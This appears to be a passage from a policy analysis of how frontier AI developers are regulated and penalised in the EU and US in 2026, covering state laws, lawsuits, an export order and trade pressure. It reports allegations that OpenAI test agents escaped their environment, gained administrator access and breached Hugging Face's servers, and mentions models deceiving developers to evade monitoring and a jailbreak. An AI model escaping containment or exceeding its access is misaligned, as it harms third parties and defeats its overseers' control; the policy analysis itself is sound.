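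A fixed daily fine is a much weaker deterrent for a company of this size. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a US Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A full year at the maximum would come to $91 million per violation, about 0.13% of OpenAI's reported run rate. Daily penalties of any size also suit only a breach that the company can end, such as refusing access to a model, and not a completed hack or theft of weights.

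Interim orders can cost a developer more than a fine, and they take effect while the model is still current. If the EU accounted for a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, an annual run rate of $65 billion would mean about $30 million a day from EU sales. Five days without those sales would cost more revenue than the $138 million maximum fine. The loss in profit would be smaller, especially if customers could keep using older models. However, the Commission's legal basis for such orders is open to challenge, and a mistaken order is harder to undo than a mistaken fine, because a court can have the money repaid but can't restore a lost launch.

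Personal liability would punish the managers who make the decisions, not only the company. Economists justify prison sentences partly on the ground that some offenders can't pay a fine large enough to deter them. The AI Act has no penalties for individual managers of companies that make general-purpose models. Britain's Online Safety Act is a limited precedent, since senior managers can be prosecuted if their company fails to answer the regulator's requests for information. An EU version could cover false answers to the AI Office, since it is usually clear who approved them. It would be harder to apply to a poor safety decision made by dozens of people, and it might discourage employees from putting their doubts in writing. The EU would also struggle to punish a manager who stays in California.

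Compulsory insurance would influence developers before an accident, because an insurer that had to compensate victims would charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, and could insist on certain tests. Victims would also receive some money if the developer went bankrupt. Many countries already require nuclear power operators to carry insurance up to a limit, and some governments pay for part of the damage above it. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any from catastrophes caused by AI, so they would limit their cover and leave the largest harms uninsured. Like the AI Office, an insurer would need to know what goes on inside the laboratory, but it would have a commercial reason to pay for inspectors.

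## What do United States laws require, and what do they leave out?

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers, but only California's was in force by December 2026. The three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. No American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model, and Congress has passed no general statute. Most official action against developers in 2026 therefore relied on older consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business.

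### Why the home government reaches further

California can act against OpenAI before the company sells a model, because OpenAI is based in the state. A court there can order it to change how it tests its models, and can hold managers who disobey the order in contempt. The European Commission, by comparison, has its clearest authority over a model once the developer has released it in Europe.

California's suit against OpenAI is mostly about conduct before release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level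 access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI could argue to EU regulators that this was all testing, which the AI Act excludes. That argument would help it much less in California, because the laws the state relies on don't depend on whether a product is on sale.

Even California, OpenAI's home state, has had trouble getting information from the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A California judge can order the company to produce the documents and compel the engineers who ran the tests to testify. The European Commission could fine OpenAI for withholding documents, but it has no comparable power over employees in California.

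### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect a year later. All three put most of their duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
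| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, summarise risks from internal use | Largely the same as California's | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
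| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Action so far | No reported penalty | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

California's SB 53 makes some of a developer's own promises binding. The developer writes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a California Legislature analysis lists failure to follow that framework among the breaches that bring a penalty. But the developer chooses what to promise. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release risks a penalty if it skips one, but it would risk very little if it promised only to consider appropriate testing.

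The first dispute over the law came within six weeks. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally, so the state receives information about models that may never reach the market. These summaries are confidential. Legislators also dropped a requirement to publish the internal assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. From January 2027,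 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

The Assembly's analysis also records that legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so agents that break into another company's servers without injuring anyone may fall outside that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face breach met neither definition.

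New York's law leaves more room for later rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law gives the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to make rules under it as well as enforce it. The department could therefore make a vague duty more specific without another vote in the legislature. According to Davis Polk, a new office within the department can also accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's, which would spare developers from reporting the same incident twice.

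Illinois went furthest by requiring audits. An independent third party must check each year whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency also receive the redacted version, and the developer must keep the full one. If a developer redacted too much, officials would have to notice and ask for the rest.

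California may soon have rules for AI auditors too. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The article doesn't name the bills, but they are probably SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 set up a state register and standards for AI auditors, and SB 813 let the state approve private bodies to certify models. Neither version required frontier developers to undergo an audit.

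### What the state laws leave out

The three laws mostly require developers to document and disclose their safety work, and they set no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The laws also don't appear to give state officials the power to test a model themselves, which the Commission has.

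The penalties are also small. California and New York both cut them to a tenth of what legislators had first proposed. New York's had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in every eight minutes or less at its reported run rate of about $70 billion a year. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its previous year's turnover. With OpenAI's 2025 sales at roughly $20 billion, matching the largest EU fine possible in 2026 would take about 600 violations at California's maximum. If a full year's sales reached $70 billion, matching the following year's largest fine would take 2,100.

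The New York and Illinois Acts impose no penalties for violations before January 2027. Illinois' audits do not begin until 2028, and at the current pace developers will have replaced their leading models several times by then.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide and the laws are now similar. That seems right for disclosure, since a framework published for California is public everywhere. The mechanism is the same as in the Brussels effect, with the advantage that the laboratories are also in one of the states making the rules.

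No federal law requires even this kind of disclosure. The federal government can use export controls to limit what companies supply to foreigners, as it did in a June 2026 order, but those controls don't set general safety duties for domestic developers.

### Older laws with wider reach

California's suit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The first covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. For the second, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers a large part of the community and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct.

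The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted counts as one, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. With a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, far above any likely penalty under SB 53, although judges can set a lower amount.

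The injunction Bonta wants could matter more than the money. It might require OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly or to have people monitor them, and the company couldn't treat it as a cost of doing business. But a judge would have to decide from general principles what safe testing means for one company, possibly years after the events, and the result wouldn't bind OpenAI's competitors. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

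An official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters, describes the inquiry as the first formal US law enforcement investigation into the dangers of AI agents that act on their own. It concerns risks to consumers, which fits the agency's authority over unfair and deceptive business practices.

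The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can negotiate or impose orders that last for 20 years. It can also use general consumer law to make a company delete an AI model, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial recognition models with users' photos. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. A laboratory accident that harms another business rather than a consumer is also further from the agency's usual work than a false advertisement is.

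At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and other users, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads the 15 states that have demanded an account of the Hugging Face breach. Democrats won her office and the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so new attorneys general will take over some of these investigations in January.

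The attorneys general don't think their existing powers are enough. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to act immediately to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### The attempts to displace state law

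Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, which is known as preemption. Congress could therefore override SB 53 and similar state laws with a single statute, whether or not it replaced them. It has declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December negotiators left a similar proposal out of the annual defence bill.

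President Trump then tried an executive order, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. It also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws.

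An executive order can't repeal a state law. It instructs federal officials, who still need a court to agree that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal statute. There is no federal frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The Justice Department could argue instead that California is regulating commerce in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023. It upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the affected farmers were outside California.

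Elon Musk's xAI has raised a different objection in court. It claims that a Californian law violates free speech and property rights by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, as Simpson explains for the privacy association IAPP. It has also challenged Colorado's AI law. A federal judge refused to suspend the Californian law, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to The American Bazaar. That decision was preliminary and concerned training data, but developers could use the same free speech argument against SB 53, which also requires them to publish information they might prefer to keep private.

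The order may still have had some effect, because a governor who expects a federal lawsuit or a loss of funds may sign a weaker bill or none. But New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after Trump signed the order, and lawyers writing after the November elections still advised companies to keep working on compliance with state laws.

### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a federal standard is a voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They promised outside audits, board oversight and "robust internal controls". If they meet their target of hiring an auditor by the end of 2026, the audits will start about a year before Illinois can require any.

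Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force. Congress did not authorise it, so no agency has the power to punish a company that ignores it. It doesn't look like a contract either, because the government doesn't appear to have given the companies anything in return that it could take back. A signatory that never hires an auditor would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger could be serious for a company that relies on federal contracts or permits, but it would depend on the president's mood and interests rather than on what the company had done.

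The FTC or a state could still bring a consumer protection case, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier safety claims. But a promise that a company "will aim to" do something is hard to prove false.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), though the question doesn't separate worries about dangerous models from worries about electricity bills.

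Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Several would fill gaps in the state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The audit requirement could come close to a licence, depending on what happened after a failed audit.

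Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal if a person did it. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access to a computer without permission, and it would be difficult to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face breach. Under Trahan's draft, the victim apparently wouldn't have to prove intent.

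She is also reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The new version would preempt only less strict state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

Passing any of these measures normally takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote, so Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, that takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

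A few Republicans might join them. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill to make developers liable for harm, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act among the proposals with bipartisan appeal. But Republicans would find it harder to override a president of their own party than to vote for a bill. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a law that the government needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump could veto that too, as he did in 2020, though Congress overrode him.

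Democrats also disagree with each other. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed favours an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Others would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. According to the National Law Review article, hearings and narrower measures are the most likely result before the 2028 elections, unless there is a major incident.

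Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January their committees can issue subpoenas. Hearings and subpoenas could bring out facts that the Commission and California have struggled to get. However, they don't give Congress the power to fine a developer for poor testing, and the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, decides whether to bring criminal charges against someone who defies a subpoena.

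### The case for federal restraint

Trump's order presents AI as a race against foreign adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. He has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital in California in 2026. About half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A rule that slowed those two companies could therefore cost the public a lot of money. But California, the state that gains most from them, has also regulated AI and sued OpenAI, so its officials evidently don't think the revenue is reason enough to leave the companies alone.

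Londono (2026) makes a more moderate case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Because any bill has to survive Trump's veto, he sees a chance for light-touch rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. On this view, the veto is useful because it rules out what he calls heavy-handed regulation.

Some critics also object, on practical grounds, to regulating before anyone knows what to require. TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to the Daily Herald. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, similarly said the first version of the RAISE Act lacked specificity. These are good reasons to write standards before imposing large penalties, but not to oppose federal legislation as such, since Cantwell's plan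 would have NIST write the standards.

The complaint about 50 different state laws is overstated for now, because the three frontier laws are so similar and apply mainly to companies that can afford lawyers. That could change, since Democrats took full control of six more states in November and each could add its own definitions and deadlines. A federal law would solve that problem only if it replaced the state laws, but most Democratic proposals would let states keep stricter ones. Trump may refuse to sign a bill that doesn't replace state laws, and Democrats would then have to decide whether the federal rules were strong enough to justify giving up SB 53 and the Illinois audits.

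## Can the United States stop Europe from enforcing its rules?

No American official can cancel a European Commission decision, but the US government can make enforcement expensive for Europe. It has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules several times since 2025, though there is no sign that the Commission withdrew a fine or an order in response. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a more drastic power when it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

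### Tariffs and trade investigations

President Trump's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US Trade Representative to investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and then impose tariffs. He has relied on it since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. An investigation takes months, so the EU has time to negotiate. Both sides also have a deal to protect, the Turnberry agreement of July 2025, which caps American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%.

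In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes and rules that they would face "substantial additional tariffs" and restrictions on exports of American technology such as chips (DW, *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*). A month later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump hinted at a Section 301 investigation (National Herald, *Trump threatens tariffs after EU fines Google €2.95 billion over adtech dominance*). In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on European imports over digital taxes, though PBS noted that it was unclear how he would impose it. He doesn't appear to have carried out any of these threats, and the EU kept both its digital laws and the fine. American pressure may have affected the fine's timing, since the Commission reportedly delayed it for a few days because of worries about US tariffs on European cars.

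The strongest US reaction came after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained the same day that EU fines on Google totalled more than 2% of the EU's budget. He said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that real dialogue needed "a ceasefire". Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* reports that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation a day later and predicted that "the penalties will be entirely reversed". Trump probably never opened the investigation, because an opinion column in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to start it formally on 28 November.

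The Commission did not reverse the fine. Google had 60 days to change its conduct or risk daily penalties, and by October it had begun changing its search results and the fees it charges app developers, according to SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*. Google has also challenged two other July decisions in the EU's General Court, which order it to open Android features to rival AI assistants and to share search data (Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026)). In December the Commission was still investigating Meta over addictive design and its efforts to keep out children under 13 (inSüdthüringen).

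Trump and Greer say that the EU singles out American companies. European politicians have sometimes helped their case, for example when France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called a large Google fine "a new revenue stream". The EU's enforcement record only partly supports their claim. Every fine under the Digital Markets Act has gone to an American company, but Chinese companies account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to both Chinese and American developers.

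A tariff could still cost Europe far more than any AI fine brings in. On 25 November 2026 Greer's office proposed tariffs on 14 economies in a separate case about excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) puts the rate for EU goods at up to 15%, or 20% if Greer's office considers consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra five percentage points on all those exports would come to about €26 billion a year, around 30 times the Google fine. Exemptions would lower the figure, and American importers would bear some of the cost. But German carmakers could lose sales because of a decision about an AI company in San Francisco, and they would complain to Berlin.

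Commission spokesman Olof Gill rejected the finding and said the EU expected Washington to respect the 15% ceiling (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*). The proposal does not tie the higher rate to digital rules, but Greer could still use it as a bargaining chip, since he has already said that the EU's treatment of technology companies puts stable trade at risk.

Threats probably work best on decisions the Commission hasn't taken yet. Withdrawing a fine it had already announced would be embarrassing, but it has wide discretion over whether to open a case and how fast to pursue it. If fear of tariffs stopped it from opening a case, outsiders would never know. Washington has also had some success with laws the EU was only considering. Townhall points out that in the 2025 trade deal the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would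 charge large internet services. A European Parliament committee took the idea up again in November 2026.

According to TechSpot, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told CNBC that Europe needs data centres, data and the "United States AI hardware stack", and that it can't keep changing its rules and imposing huge fines on the companies that supply them. He was describing what would happen if those companies left, and did not announce an American ban. No restriction on chips for the EU appears to have followed, and no EU decision appears to have changed.

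### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which many people considered the most capable model open to the public. A limited group of users had Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the company received an "is-informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, without first making a general rule.

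According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Because US export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world rather than try to separate Americans from foreigners, and left its older models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm also explains that checking nationality is difficult because many requests reach a model through a customer's own software or through AI agents, without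 anyone logging in to Anthropic.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. It had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. It obeyed the directive anyway, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

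Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

The department first let specific trusted partners use the models, then withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his officials' assessment of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

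The US government bound a leading developer within hours and got changes to its product within 18 days. The Commission's quickest fines under its two newest digital laws took 13 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fine requires evidence and a hearing, and the Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market should be much faster. But that power can be challenged in court, whereas US law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

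Acting this quickly has drawbacks even for people who want strict rules. Anthropic had to work out for itself what the government objected to, and another developer could not tell from the public record how to avoid the same treatment. An official could use this power against a dangerous model, but also to favour one company or to win a trade dispute.

The order also closed the European market from the outside. The Commission's leverage depends on developers expecting to earn money in Europe, and for 18 days Anthropic couldn't offer most Europeans its best models, however well it complied with the AI Act. In the earlier example of a duty that can't be limited to Europe, the developer complied if *D*, the cost of delaying its launch worldwide, was below 8. Now let *q* be the share of its European profit of 10 that it expects to lose because Washington blocks sales. Staying is worth 10(1 −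 *q*), and the developer complies only if

*D* < 8 − 10*q*.

If *q* is one fifth, the limit falls from 8 to 6. The EU would lose most of its influence only if a developer expected long or frequent blocks. The order may also make the Commission more hesitant to withdraw a model itself, since officials will have seen European businesses lose one overnight.

A long block would hurt the United States too. Its developers would lose foreign sales, and in June American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else. An order aimed only at customers in the EU would spare American customers, since developers already restrict services by country. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the June order was related to EU regulation, but it gave Washington a method it could use in a dispute over that regulation.

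Europe responded cautiously, and the Commission doesn't appear to have retaliated. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the Commission assessed the practical effects and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with G7 leaders. The EU called for cooperation on frontier AI (MLex, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, acknowledging that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

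### What Europe depends on

The market research firm Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market. Europe is also weak in the specialised computing that frontier AI needs. *Build AI, Don’t Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites a ranking of companies that rent out large clusters of AI chips. Only three companies in its top three tiers have their headquarters in the EU, and one of them, Nebius, emerged from the Russian company Yandex. In April 2026 the Commission chose four providers for a "sovereign cloud" contract worth up to €180 million, and only one of them is in the top three tiers. Barczentewicz's institute takes money from companies with interests on both sides of the debate, but the ranking comes from a separate research firm, SemiAnalysis.

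More money would not quickly solve the chip problem. Nvidia decides who gets its chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply much of the memory. Barczentewicz expects shortages until at least 2027, and the biggest buyers have already signed multi-year contracts.

Europeans have more choice among models, but much of it is Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the American share of tokens (fragments of text) fell from around 70% in 2025 to about 30% a year later, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The token shares measure volume on one platform, however, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. A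 European business that needs the best model and loses Claude would probably switch to another American developer, whose models Washington could cut off in the same way.

Europe's greatest strength is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can't expand production of those chips without them. In theory the Dutch government could refuse export licences until Washington backed down. But machines already in Taiwan would keep working, so American developers might not feel a shortage for a long time. TSMC and Samsung would suffer first, and Europe would want the support of Taiwan and South Korea. Washington could also cut off the American parts and software that ASML depends on, including light sources made in San Diego.

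### The EU's possible answers

The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 to respond when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a decision by the EU or a member state. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. Member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion, which requires the support of 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must try to negotiate before it imposes countermeasures. These can include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services or intellectual property rights, so the EU could respond to a tariff on cars by restricting American technology companies.

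Trump's July threat fits the definition well because he linked a tariff to the reversal of a fine. The June export order is a weaker fit, since its stated purpose was national security and it contained no demand on the EU. The instrument is also too slow for a sudden loss of access. Its first two stages can take about six months, ten times as long as the June order lasted. And if the EU answered a block on American models by restricting other American AI services, European users would lose those too. The instrument is more useful against tariffs, and mainly as a threat. None of the reports on the July dispute mentions the Commission opening a case.

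Building more computing capacity in Europe would reduce the danger, but slowly. Ursula von der Leyen said in November that the EU needed at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" and was mobilising about €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories, or very large computing centres (The Brussels Times). Anthropic alone has committed to spend more than that, mostly on computing power. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* calls the idea that European firms will soon catch up with the American laboratories fanciful. It recommends building data centres, and making them easier to finance, as a source of leverage. A developer that relied on servers in France or Finland would have something valuable within a European government's reach. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, recommends putting Europe's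 industrial strengths first while still investing in the rest.

European governments could also use procurement, but they disagree about how strictly to limit foreign providers. In March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked the Commission to reserve a share of public contracts for European providers and to exclude companies subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. France supports similar limits, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly prefer to manage risks case by case.

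The companies would profit from such a rule, but their argument that a provider outside American control is harder for Washington to switch off looks stronger after June. Barczentewicz replies that Europe would be limiting its own access to the best technology, because excluding foreign suppliers does not create local ones. He adds that European ownership does not guarantee immunity, since a Canadian authority ordered the French company OVH to hand over data stored in Europe. That case concerned access to data, however, so it is weak evidence on whether a foreign government could shut a service down.

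Businesses can protect themselves more cheaply by keeping a downloadable model in reserve. Washington can't disable a copy that already runs on a server in Frankfurt, and Barczentewicz accepts that such models are good enough for many tasks. But the strongest ones are often Chinese, and downloadable models are the hardest for the Commission to withdraw from the market. Relying more on downloadable models would make European companies safer from American orders, but it would also make the AI Act harder to enforce.

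Joint action would give Europe more bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together control much of the chip supply chain, and Greer's November proposal covers all of them. But each has its own trade arrangement with Washington to protect, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American military support, so any of them might prefer to settle separately.

### Closer ties with Washington

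The United States has offered its partners a different kind of security through Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains. In November 2026 it wanted to expand the alliance into a wider economic security pact, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). EU countries objected to vague definitions and the term "superintelligence", and worried about their freedom to regulate. The United States planned for partners to endorse the pact in San Francisco on 15 November. The San Francisco Declaration, which ten countries signed a day later, appears to be the result.

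Supporters of closer ties can argue that a reliable ally gets better treatment. In June, the Commerce Department restored access for trusted partners before everyone else. Barczentewicz wants Europe to strengthen its position within the Western system of technology controls because no alternative source of frontier computing exists yet. Cooperation would also cost much less than building an alternative.

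But being a US ally did not protect anyone on 12 June. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and British customers still lost access to the model. Sevenard and Cook conclude that writing rules is no substitute for having the technology, and they doubt that Europe can build it fast enough. Their doubt is reasonable, and it gives Europe a reason to keep the Americans cooperative while it builds its own technology. The two strategies may therefore conflict less than their supporters think.

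A pact could help or hinder enforcement, depending on its terms. If Washington promised notice before any future block and continued access during trade disputes, the Commission could act against an American developer with less fear of losing access to its models. If Europe had to go easy on American developers in return, it would keep the models, but its rules would lose much of their purpose. The promises of notice and continued access would be hard to get, because Trump would be limiting a power that had just proved effective.

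## Do commercial incentives push developers to resist binding rules or to ask for them?

Commercial incentives push developers both to resist binding rules and to ask for them. A developer has good reason to fight a rule that slows only itself, because that helps its rivals, but a rule that slows all developers equally can leave each one better off than an unrestrained race would. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for binding national rules, while OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to a political network that wants light regulation.

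### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between caution and speed, where caution means finishing the safety work on one model before starting the next. The invented numbers below are their profits.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A is fast | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

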